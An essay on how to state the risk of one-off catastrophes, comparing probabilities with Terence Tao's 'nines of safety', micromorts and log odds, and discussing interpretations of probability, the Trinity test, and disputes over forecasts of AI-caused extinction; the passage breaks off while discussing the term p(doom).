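# Stating the risk of a one-off catastrophe: probabilities or standard units of safety

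## Two ways to state a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the chance of a harm on the scale of a whole society or the whole human species. Some of these harms, such as epidemics, famines and great earthquakes, recur, so people can count them. Others, such as human extinction, can happen only once. People must still make decisions about these risks beforehand, such as whether a health ministry should allow experiments on a dangerous virus or a space agency should pay for an asteroid search. To decide, they will want to know how large the risk is.

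People ordinarily state the risk of a catastrophe as a probability, usually written as a percentage. An alternative is a standard unit of safety, similar to earthquake magnitude, which officials could apply to surgery, air travel and extinction alike. The mathematician Terence Tao proposed one such unit, "nines of safety", in October 2021. Some people favour such units because they think probabilities suit events that repeat and are poorly suited to an event that can happen only once.

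### The basic terms

A one-off event is one that can happen at most once, or that has no past cases close enough to count. The first problem with giving it a probability is that "probability" has at least two meanings.

A probability can be read as a frequency, the share of cases in a series in which an outcome occurs. *Interpretations of probability*, a chapter of Durham University course notes, applies this reading to experiments that someone could repeat indefinitely under essentially unchanged conditions, with results that settle into a long-run pattern, such as rolling a die. The chapter also describes a subjective reading, which it also calls the betting approach. On that reading, the number is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed on a scale from 0 to 1.

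Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends putting a probability on a one-off event, such as a 45% chance that people will land on Mars before 2050. It contrasts this with a claim about the share of white balls in an urn, which anyone can test by drawing a hundred balls. The Mars figure seems arbitrary by comparison, and 45.11782% would sound absurd, though it might be exactly right for the urn. The essay's defence begins from the point that everyone finds it useful to say that people *probably* won't land on Mars before 2050.

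A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new case. Earlier flights of similar aircraft can serve as the reference class for an airliner's next flight, but there is no obvious one for the extinction of humanity by its own inventions. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a 1% chance of a thousand deaths counts as ten expected deaths. Decision-makers can use expected loss to weigh a precaution's benefit against its cost, but only if they have a probability for the harm.

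### Tao's nines

Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, made his proposal on his blog. He argued that people without much mathematical training often cannot tell whether a percentage is good or bad, because that depends on what it measures. Winning 60% of the vote in a two-party election is a landslide, but a 60% chance of surviving surgery is very low. American rules require action when lead in drinking water exceeds 15 parts per billion, which is only 0.0000015%.

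One reader objected that the election figure is a share of votes, not the chance of winning with that share. The objection is correct but only slightly weakens Tao's point, because he was complaining about all uses of percentages, for proportions as well as probabilities. He proposed a separate unit for one class of probabilities, those of avoiding a very bad outcome such as death, accident or illness.

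Engineers already count nines when they describe how reliably a service stays available, or how pure a material is. A server that works 99.9% of the time has "three nines". Tao carried the habit over to safety and gave it a formula. If *p* is the probability of failure, the number of nines of safety *n* is

*n* = −log₁₀(*p*), or equivalently *p* = 10⁻ⁿ.

Each whole nine therefore divides the chance of failure by ten. The formula also allows fractions of a nine, which counting digits would not.

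| Chance of the safe outcome | Chance of failure | Nines of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.3 |
| 98% | 2% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 1% | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3.0 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 4.0 |
| 100% | 0% | infinite |

Tao illustrates the low end of the scale with the Roman punishment of decimation, which gave each soldier exactly one nine of safety, and a round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, which gives 0.8 nines. Any such figure is incomplete without the number of people exposed and the length of the exposure, because increasing either lowers the figure.

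He rounded everything to one decimal place. He noted that such probabilities are uncertain and that some of his later rules for combining nines rely on approximations, so further digits would mean little. The rounding is less coarse than it looks, because a tenth of a nine changes the risk by a factor of only about 1.26. For example, "2.0 nines" covers risks from roughly 0.9% to 1.1%.

Tao's unit spaces success rates differently from percentages. A 99% success rate means half as many failures as a 98% rate, and the two are 0.3 apart in Tao's unit. Rates of 50% and 51% are only 0.01 apart. *Nines of Reliability*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, gives a similar example. Raising a system's reliability from 62% to 63% adds 0.012 nines, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.301. The textbook concludes that the second improvement is about 25 times more meaningful.

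That conclusion depends on the system running repeatedly. Suppose instead that it runs once and that a failure would kill a thousand people. Either improvement then removes one percentage point of risk and ten expected deaths, so the two are worth the same in terms of expected loss. If the system runs until it fails, 98% reliability means an average of 50 runs, including the failure, and 99% means 100, while the step from 62% to 63% raises the average only from about 2.6 to 2.7. The textbook is describing repeated runs when it says that, against a risk of ruin, an extra nine multiplies expected lifespan by ten. A disaster that can happen only once may well be a risk every year until it happens, so the condition is often met. Still, repeated exposure is an odd justification for a unit that some people recommend because the event is unique.

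The unit also does not remove the dependence on context that Tao began with. When a reader asked what it offered beyond elegance, he replied that it allows a fairer comparison between risks. People put up with weather forecasts that are wrong a quarter of the time (0.6 nines), but most would refuse to board an aircraft with a 0.1% chance of crashing (three nines). The example shows how far apart the two tolerances are. But three nines is far more safety than a picnic needs and far too little for a flight, and a reader cannot tell that from the number alone. Another reader made the same point by noting that at a 10% chance of rain, one person packs gumboots and another a Hawaiian shirt. Someone still has to supply the safety threshold, which is the highest risk that a rule allows or a decision-maker will accept.

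A standard unit of risk need not be logarithmic, either. Around 1970, risk assessors wanted a term for very small risks of death that would not frighten people. According to Gizmodo's *Yes, there is such a thing as a “unit” of death*, Ronald A. Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, came up with the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of dying. One micromort corresponds to six nines of safety against death. Doubling that risk gives two micromorts, but lowers the number of nines from 6.0 to 5.7. The micromort has much of what Tao wanted, since it applies to one kind of bad outcome and avoids a string of zeros. It also keeps the arithmetic of ordinary probabilities.

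### Existential risk in nines

Tao's examples were mostly of risks with plentiful records, such as car accidents, lightning and COVID-19. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do good most effectively, summarised the proposal and asked whether it would also help with one-off catastrophes that could cause human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, known as existential risks. As a trial, the member converted the estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) into Tao's units. Ord's figures are his own credences about the following hundred years.

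| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate | As a percentage | Nines of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 9.0 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 6.0 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 4.0 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 4.0 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.0 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.0 |
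| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 1.5 |
| Unaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human ones) | 1 in 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Total existential risk | 1 in 6 | 17% | 0.8 |

The forum's version of this table wrongly gives 1.7 nines for unaligned AI. The post first gave Ord's estimate as 1 in 50, which is 1.7 nines. A commenter pointed out that the book gives 1 in 10, which is 1 nine, and the poster corrected the odds but not the nines. The uncorrected figure understates the largest single risk in the table by a factor of five. An error of the same size in the percentage column, 2% next to "1 in 10", would have been hard to miss. One slip proves little about readers in general, but critics of the unit would expect slips of this kind.

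Nines make the small risks at the top of the table easier to compare, because 6 and 9 are easier to tell apart at a glance than 0.0001% and 0.0000001%. They help less with the larger risks lower down. Percentages show that AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total, 10 points out of 17, but the same figures in nines, 1.0 and 0.8, can't be read as a part and a whole. The decimals also suggest more precision than Ord claimed. He warned readers that his figures were neither objective nor precise and that he meant them to show the right order of magnitude, for which whole nines would be enough.

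One commenter argued that a special unit may be worth having for probabilities below about 0.1%, because people have no feel for such small numbers, but that above this level they do, and an extra layer of abstraction gets in the way of the message. The commenter was concerned that many people think the case for reducing existential risk depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake. "A 10% chance that we all die by the end of the century" would tell these people something new, while "one nine of safety" would confuse them. The objection is a good one for Ord's table, since nearly all of his total comes from sources that he put above 1%.

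The unit works even worse for people more pessimistic than Ord. Any chance of disaster above about 89% rounds to 0.0 nines, so 90% and 99% risks look identical. The forum post acknowledged that readers who thought Ord's estimates far too low might have a case against nines. One commenter suggested "nines of unsafety" for pessimists, where two nines would mean a 99% chance of doom.

Log odds handle this better. They are the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to the probability of its opposite. In base 10, the log odds of safety are 0 for a 50% risk, about 2 for a 1% risk and about −2 for a 99% risk, so the scale is equally fine at both ends. For small risks, they nearly equal the number of nines. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, used them to state the safety standards of various fields, on the ground that a number like 0.9999 is hard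 to read; its log odds are almost exactly 4. Howes (2021), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, applied them to extinction, starting from a model that multiplies the chance that a disaster begins by the chances that it then spreads and then kills everyone.

### The objection from repeated events

Most of the forum's commenters argued about whether people would understand the unit. One sympathetic commenter liked that it turns safety into a noun, because "two nines of safety" sounds like something an agency could make or buy, while "99% safe" sounds like an impression. But the same commenter worried that the unit, meant as a cure for innumeracy, needs a lengthy explanation, and suspected that many people do not know that a magnitude 6 earthquake is ten times as powerful as a magnitude 5. (The recorded waves have ten times the amplitude, but the energy is about thirty-two times as great.)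 The commenter thought it simpler to say that a measure makes people ten times safer. Another critic asked what an ordinary reader would do with 0.83 nines, and recommended using familiar numbers better, by saying that the risk has tripled from 0.1% to 0.3% rather than that safety has slipped from 99.9% to 99.7%. These are guesses about readers, which only experiments on how people read numbers can settle.

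The sympathetic commenter also suggested that percentages might suit one-off risks best. A ratio works well when there is a record of past cases, as in one person in ten million killed by lightning each year. With a ratio for extinction, the reader has to imagine six Earths, one of which perishes this century, and the commenter found 17% easier to think about.

By contrast, another commenter welcomed Tao's proposal, though they would have liked log odds even more. They argued that talking about probabilities makes sense "for repeated events where we care about the proportion ...", and that existential risk is not like that.

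Taken literally, the reason does not support the proposal, because Tao's formula takes a probability as its input. To say that humanity has 1.0 nines of safety against unaligned AI, someone must first put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10, so anyone who accepts the 1.0 also accepts the 10%. If that probability is meaningless because there is only one humanity and one coming century, so is its logarithm. The same is true of log odds and micromorts.

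A more charitable reading is that the commenter objected to *percentages*. Across a long series of cases, each percentage point is worth the same, one more good outcome per hundred, and a linear scale shows this accurately. Faced with a single catastrophe, people may care more about how many times smaller a precaution makes the risk, which a logarithmic scale shows. That preference is reasonable but disputable, since equal reductions in percentage points reduce expected loss by equal amounts even when the event can happen only once. Both sides of this dispute already have a probability and disagree only about how to write it.

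The commenter's sentence combines two doubts that need different answers. The first is about what the probability of a one-off event means, or where the number came from. Nines of safety are probabilities on another scale, so this doubt applies equally to them. The second is about scale, such as the complaint that 98% and 99% look alike, and a change of unit can resolve it.

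## Deciding what a probability of a one-off event means

Philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about whether a single event can have a probability. Someone who thinks that "a 10% chance of extinction" is meaningless will give it no weight in a decision, while someone who reads it as an expert's degree of belief will want to know what that belief is based on.

### Frequencies and propensities

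The English logician John Venn, in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), held that probability concerns proportions in long series of cases. The mathematician Richard von Mises made this idea exact in 1919. He held that a probability belongs only to what he called a collective, an endless sequence of results such as coin tosses. As the sequence grows, the share of heads must approach a fixed limit, which is the probability of heads. The share must also approach the same limit among any tosses that someone picks out without knowing their results in advance, such as every third toss or every toss that follows two tails. Otherwise a gambler could win by betting only on those tosses.

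A single event is not a sequence, so it has no probability in this sense. Von Mises thought that an insurer could give the probability of death for a large group of forty-year-old men, but that the phrase had no meaning when applied to one of them. His objection therefore rules out probabilities for individual cases of everyday risks as well as for extinction. On this view, when a surgeon tells a patient that she has a 2% chance of dying on the operating table, the figure describes only the death rate in a large group of patients.

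Hans Reichenbach, who also defined probability as frequency, wanted people to be able to act on single cases. He proposed that they take the frequency from the narrowest class of past cases with reliable statistics and treat it as a wager about the current case. Human extinction has no such class, so his rule gives no figure for it either, but only because the records are missing.

Karl Popper objected to the frequency view in the 1950s. In his example, someone throws a loaded die that shows a six a quarter of the time, and slips two or three throws of a fair die into the long sequence. The frequency of sixes in the whole sequence stays at one in four, yet the chance of a six on each fair throw is surely one in six. A frequentist can answer that the fair throws belong to a separate sequence. Popper took that answer as a concession, because only the conditions that produce the throws make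 the sequences separate. He concluded that a probability is a propensity, a tendency of a physical arrangement to produce a result, and that an arrangement can have one even if it exists only once.

A one-off event can have a probability if probabilities are propensities, but this doesn't help anyone find it. People can estimate a die's propensity to land on a given face by throwing it many times, but for an arrangement that will exist only once, they need a theory of how it works. If the laws of physics already determine the outcome, the propensity is 0 or 1.

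### Credences and the Dutch book

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, took probability to be a particular person's degree of belief, or credence, and measured it by the bets that person would accept. Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the definition. If a ticket pays £1 when an event happens and nothing when it does not, a person's credence in the event is 0.2 if 20p is the price at which she would either buy or sell the ticket. This definition can be applied to a one-off event because it does not require the event to belong to a series.

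Credences can still be wrong by being logically inconsistent with each other. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the first person on Mars will arrive before 2050 on an American mission, a 15% chance that the first person will arrive before 2050 on a Chinese mission, and a 30% chance that one or the other will happen. Leaving joint missions aside, the two missions cannot both be first, so the last figure should be the sum of the other two, 35%.

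A bettor can exploit the mistake with tickets that each pay £100 if they win. He sells the analyst a ticket on America being first for £20 and a ticket on China being first for £15. He then buys from her, for £30, a ticket that pays if either country is first. She considers all three prices fair, but she has paid £35 and received £30, and she loses that £5 whatever happens because any payout she owes him equals one he owes her.

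| First on Mars before 2050 | Analyst collects | Analyst pays out | Her final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American mission | £100 | £100 | −£5 |
| Chinese mission | £100 | £100 | −£5 |
| Another country, or nobody | £0 | £0 | −£5 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Ramsey noted that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is open to one. As Hájek observes, this alone proves little, since people who obey the rules might be open to one too. John Kemeny proved in 1955 that they are not. If the analyst raises her 30% to 35%, her credences become coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, and the bettor is no longer certain to profit.

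Coherence governs how credences fit together but barely limits how high they can be. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and the chance of survival at 90% is coherent, and so is someone who puts the risk at one in a billion and survival at 99.9999999%. De Finetti's only further requirement was that people who become certain of a piece of evidence should adopt the credences they previously held on the supposition that it was true. Hájek remarks that these requirements permit beliefs that most people would call crazy. The Dutch book argument answers von Mises by giving the probability of a one-off event a clear meaning, but it gives a minister no reason to prefer one adviser's figure to another's.

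Betting is also an awkward way to measure credence in the end of the world, since nobody could collect the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. We can't infer from his stake how likely he thought that was. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach would instead ask which odds a person considers fair, whether or not anyone places the bet. This approach can be applied to extinction, but without the prospect of losing money, people lose a reason to answer carefully.

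The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson defends a reading in which a probability is how likely a hypothesis is on the present evidence. This differs from physical chance, because a true law of nature may be improbable on that evidence. It also doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, because the evidence may count strongly against something that everybody believes. This reading is probably the closest to what a government wants from its advisers. However, Williamson declines to say how to measure such probabilities, and some philosophers doubt that they exist.

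### The reference class problem

Past records rarely narrow the coherent credences to one figure. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and benefits nine in ten people with consumption, the old name for tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has consumption. His chance of benefiting is 10% by one record and 90% by the other, and both records can be accurate. Reichenbach would look for records of English people with consumption. There may be few such records, and adding Smith's age, income, family history and every other detail would leave a class containing only him.

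Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem also affects other interpretations of probability, although many people regard it as a problem for frequentists alone. A propensity depends on the arrangement that produces the result, and someone has to decide which features belong to that arrangement. "A coin toss" and "a toss of this coin with this much force" may have different propensities. People who use credences can avoid the problem only by allowing any coherent number, and then the number is no guide to action. If they require a credence to match something in the world, they have to choose what it should match.

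Ramsey's account of a reasonable credence depends on how the event is classified. He said that when a person sees a yellow toadstool and expects it to be unwholesome, the best credence is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. But toadstools that share its size, smell and habitat may be unwholesome more or less often than yellow ones.

Hájek suggested treating conditional probabilities as basic, so that Smith has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has consumption. This removes the contradiction, but Smith's doctor must still decide which condition to use. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) offers statistical tools that reduce the problem for systems making many individual predictions at once. These tools cannot solve it for one individual, and a forecast of human extinction is about only one case.

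### The Trinity test

American scientists faced a one-off risk of this kind before they exploded the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that each fusion could release up to 17.7 million electronvolts. If enough of this energy heated the surrounding nitrogen, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the matter to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, found ignition extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski later made more thorough calculations.

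Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the analysis in a secret report in 1946. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast hot air would lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Where they lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as readily as their size allows. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, puts the lowest ratio of losses to gains at about 1.6. It occurred at temperatures thousands of times higher than at the centre of the Sun, far hotter than any weapon then under consideration could make the air.

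The three physicists gave no probability of ignition. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) notes that they did allow for a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and that they recommended further work.

In a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, the novelist Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the Earth above about three in a million, and that the result was slightly below that. Three in a million is 5.5 nines of safety. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, but he found no sign that Compton ever corrected Buck.

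Bethe rejected the figure when a radiation physicist cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. He replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". When Kent asked for his view through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe answered that Konopinski's analysis allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise. He called the figure "far, far too large" and suspected that Compton had made it up.

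Bethe and Compton need not contradict each other if Bethe meant physical chance and Compton meant credence. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a tossed coin hidden under a hand. The coin has already landed, but someone who has not seen it can reasonably have a credence of 50% in heads. In the same way, the properties of nitrogen had already determined whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. A million identical tests on a million Earths would have destroyed none of them or, if the physicists had badly misunderstood nitrogen, practically all of them. Three in a million therefore makes sense as a measure of Compton's remaining doubt about the calculations, but not as a frequency or a propensity.

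Compton also had reason to be less certain than Bethe, who told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had not seen the calculations. Nobody in 1945 had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke conclude that physicists could not yet call ignition impossible. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions about the test had rested on longer extrapolations. He was treating the risk as dependent on what people know. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found it less likely than Teller's group had assumed. This gave people less reason to fear ignition, although nitrogen itself had not changed.

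Bethe sometimes spoke in degrees of likelihood. Soon after the war, Time reported, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Calling Compton's number "far, far too large" also compares it with a lower one. Bethe was talking about physical chance again if that lower number was zero, but he did have a credence if it was merely tiny.

This supports Compton's decision to give a number, but not his choice of three in a million. Nobody has shown why that was a better credence in 1945 than three in a thousand or three in a billion. The physicists' bets don't help justify the figure. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether the test would destroy the world, and General Leslie Groves, who disapproved at first, later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves.

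### Whether governments must justify the figure

Compton was deciding in secret and owed the public no explanation at the time, but a government that restricts what its citizens may do does owe them one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) base their argument on this duty in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they don't mind people forecasting extinction by AI as an academic exercise, but they object to governments acting on the forecasts. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a policymaker who relies on a forecaster's number must be able to explain it to the public.

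Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify such a number to a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or trust in the forecaster's judgement. Induction works well for car insurance, where the choice of reference class might change the estimate by only 20%. It is less reliable for political events such as a country leaving the euro. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

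Deducing a probability requires a trustworthy model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Asteroid impacts come close to this. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, some forecasters start from the assumption that a machine would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and the assumption does not address loss of control.

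The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among specialist forecasters was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. After months of trying to persuade each other, few participants had changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. They also argue that a good record on other questions would not show which of these forecasters to trust.

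They are right to demand reasons, and Compton's three in a million would not have met that demand. Their claim that every route fails is less convincing. They concede that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree and that past breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative insight. Such evidence can make some credences unreasonable, even if it cannot narrow the rest to within a factor of ten. It may be enough to justify a precaution with few drawbacks but not a ban with serious ones.

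They also place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. This seems right for a rule against publishing AI models, which takes a freedom from identifiable people. It would have been wrong for Trinity, where the people who wanted to go ahead were exposing everyone else to the risk and could fairly have been asked for their reasons. People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about which of these cases AI development resembles.

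Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions when forecasts are so unreliable, and why a policy should not also have to do good if the risk is high. The essay answers neither question. Its central argument gives governments as much reason to distrust low estimates as high ones.

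### The defence of numbers

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had already defended probabilities for such events in his essay on Mars landings. He argues that words like "unlikely" are too coarse. People are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Pluto would take luck and effort, while reaching Andromeda would take new physics. Speakers could invent more phrases for such differences, but they would have to make sure everyone understood them the same way. Percentages already offer a hundred levels in an agreed order. A space agency might act differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% chance, although both are "unlikely".

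Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, addressed this point in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She cited a survey of 23 NATO officers who attached widely different percentages to the same phrases. She noted that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use words such as "negligible" without saying what range they mean.

A percentage conveys a belief more exactly than an adjective, but listeners may still disagree about whether it is high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would have used that label only for a figure about a thousand times smaller. Even an exact report of a belief is useful only if the belief has some basis.

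Alexander replies to that last complaint that a probability does not measure how much a person knows, and does not have to. He gives a credence of 50% in heads for a fair coin, for a coin with an unknown bias, and for an unknown process whose results someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The same is true of ordinary answers. Someone can say "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, based on many excellent studies, and also when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, simply because nobody has ever suggested it. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the answer can ask.

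He is right about what the number means, but a decision-maker also needs to ask how much new evidence could change it. Suppose a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias each come up heads ten times in a row. The credence in heads on the next toss stays at 50% for the fair coin. For the other, if every bias seemed equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession raises it to 11/12, or about 92%. Both coins justified the same bet before the first toss, but only the coin of unknown bias was worth testing. Similarly, a 10% risk may justify a delay if further research could quickly revise the estimate, but not if no research will change it.

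Alexander goes too far when he says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should have a credence of 50%. A puzzle in Hájek's entry shows why. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Someone who knows nothing else might put the chance that a cube's side is under half a foot at 1/2. But the cube's faces have areas of up to one square foot, and a side under half a foot means an area under a quarter of a square foot, which suggests 1/4. The same reasoning about volume gives 1/8. The estimate for AI likewise depends on how the possible outcomes are divided. Dividing the future into extinction and survival suggests 50% for extinction, while dividing it into extinction, permanent ruin and neither suggests a third. Alexander's argument does not depend on this claim, because he goes on to say that people know a good deal, for example that most technologies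 have not destroyed the world.

Alexander's other argument concerns a forecasting team called Samotsvety. He says that events to which the team gives a 17% chance, such as a president facing impeachment, happen about 17% of the time, and that an oil trader who uses its numbers will do better in the long run than one who guesses. He adds that anyone who refuses to call such a number a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. This is a good reply to someone who objects only to the word. But the evidence that the number is useful comes from a long run of other forecasts, so it supports a figure for extinction only if the team's skill carries over to that question.

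Hickman also argued that figures are useful because they change over time. In December 2021, when commentators were making contradictory predictions about a Russian invasion of Ukraine, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. She therefore considered it a strength that existential risk estimates tend to change from year to year. This is true if the changes reflect new evidence, but they are much less informative to a policymaker if they occur because different people answered.

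To show how figures reveal disagreement, she imagined an optimist who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a pessimist who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The optimist gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The pessimist gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

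The optimist's numbers are incoherent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the total risk that the optimist started with. A bettor could make a Dutch book against the optimist. Hickman described the change as tenfold, but a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is thousandfold. A tenfold rise, to one in 100,000, would have been coherent. The slip supports her case for numbers, because nobody could have found it if the optimist had said that the risk was "negligible" and would become "very small" after an attack.

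### The Popperian answer

Some of Popper's followers reject credences altogether. Popper accepted probabilities for single events as physical propensities, so these followers object to numbers that report only a state of mind. Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, argues for this view in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* (2020). He uses probabilities in his own work and accepts them when data or simulations constrain them, but he objects to Toby Ord's statement in *The Precipice* that AI has roughly a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani says another expert could announce 0.00001% with the same authority and nobody would learn anything from the exchange, because people can examine and correct an argument but not a bare number.

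Masrani was answering an earlier post in which Alexander imagined a president who learns that an alien craft will land within a day. The president has no statistical model of such visits, but will probably put the military on alert and will certainly not put banana plantations on alert. Alexander inferred that the president thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani thinks the president needs no probabilities. The president can think of possible actions, look for objections to each, ask advisers for more, and choose the action that best survives them. The president may also think of new options, which a calculation over a fixed list would miss.

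The president's choice commits him only to a range of probabilities. Suppose the alert costs $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage in an attack. If he orders it to minimise expected loss, he must think the chance of an attack is above one in a thousand. Nobody can tell from the order whether he would put the chance at 1% or 60%, and he may not know himself.

Masrani's method has more trouble with an objection that nobody can fully answer. Before Trinity, the obvious objection to going ahead was that the calculations might be wrong. Further criticism could have reduced that doubt, but the decisive measurements came years later, and Groves wanted a result before negotiations with Britain and the Soviet Union began at Potsdam. Somebody had to judge whether the remaining doubt was small enough to proceed, and that is a judgement of degree even if nobody expresses it as a number.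 Decision rules that work without probabilities face the same difficulty.

Masrani and Ben Chugg answered Alexander's Mars essay in a podcast episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. They think it insane for 50% to mean both that two outcomes are equally likely and that the speaker has no idea. The example of the two coins partly supports them, since a decision may need an account of the evidence as well as the number. They also quote the forecaster Michael Story, who says that a government facing a new disease wants to know how the virus is likely to spread and what would stop it, as well as how many cases to expect. That is good advice for anyone presenting a risk figure, but it does not show that the figure is useless, because a government that understands how a virus spreads still has to decide how many hospital beds to pay for.

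### What each view implies for nines

Nines of safety are probabilities on another scale, so each of these views applies to them too. A follower of von Mises can assign nines to an airline, but not to humanity's safety from AI. On the propensity view, the Trinity test had either infinitely many nines or practically none, depending on the physics of nitrogen, so Compton's figure of 5.5 could not have been right.

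On the credence view, 5.5 nines is a legitimate figure, but it describes Compton's confidence rather than the bomb. This is easy to forget when a risk is stated in nines. "Humanity has 1.0 nines of safety against unaligned AI" sounds like an engineer's measurement, whereas "Ord thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe" is plainly someone's opinion. Writers who use nines can avoid this problem by also naming the person who made the estimate.

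Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies at least as strongly to nines. They warn that people tend to trust a quantified risk more than a qualitative one, and a unit borrowed from engineering may well add to that trust. Nines also make disagreements look smaller. Estimates of 12% and 0.12% differ by a factor of a hundred, but in nines they are 0.9 and 2.9.

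## Defining the event and asking forecasters

If a risk figure for a one-off event is somebody's credence, we get it by asking them, and the answer depends heavily on the question. A usable question specifies what harm counts, by what date, under what conditions, and how to judge afterwards whether it happened. Discussions of AI risk often specify none of these.

### What p(doom) leaves open

The term p(doom) informally means a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an online essay whose author shares the worry, objects that people use the term for many different events. Some people mean the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, while others mean within two centuries. Still others mean the chance that everyone dies soon after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that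 can do any intellectual work a person can. This last figure leaves out the chance that nobody builds AGI.

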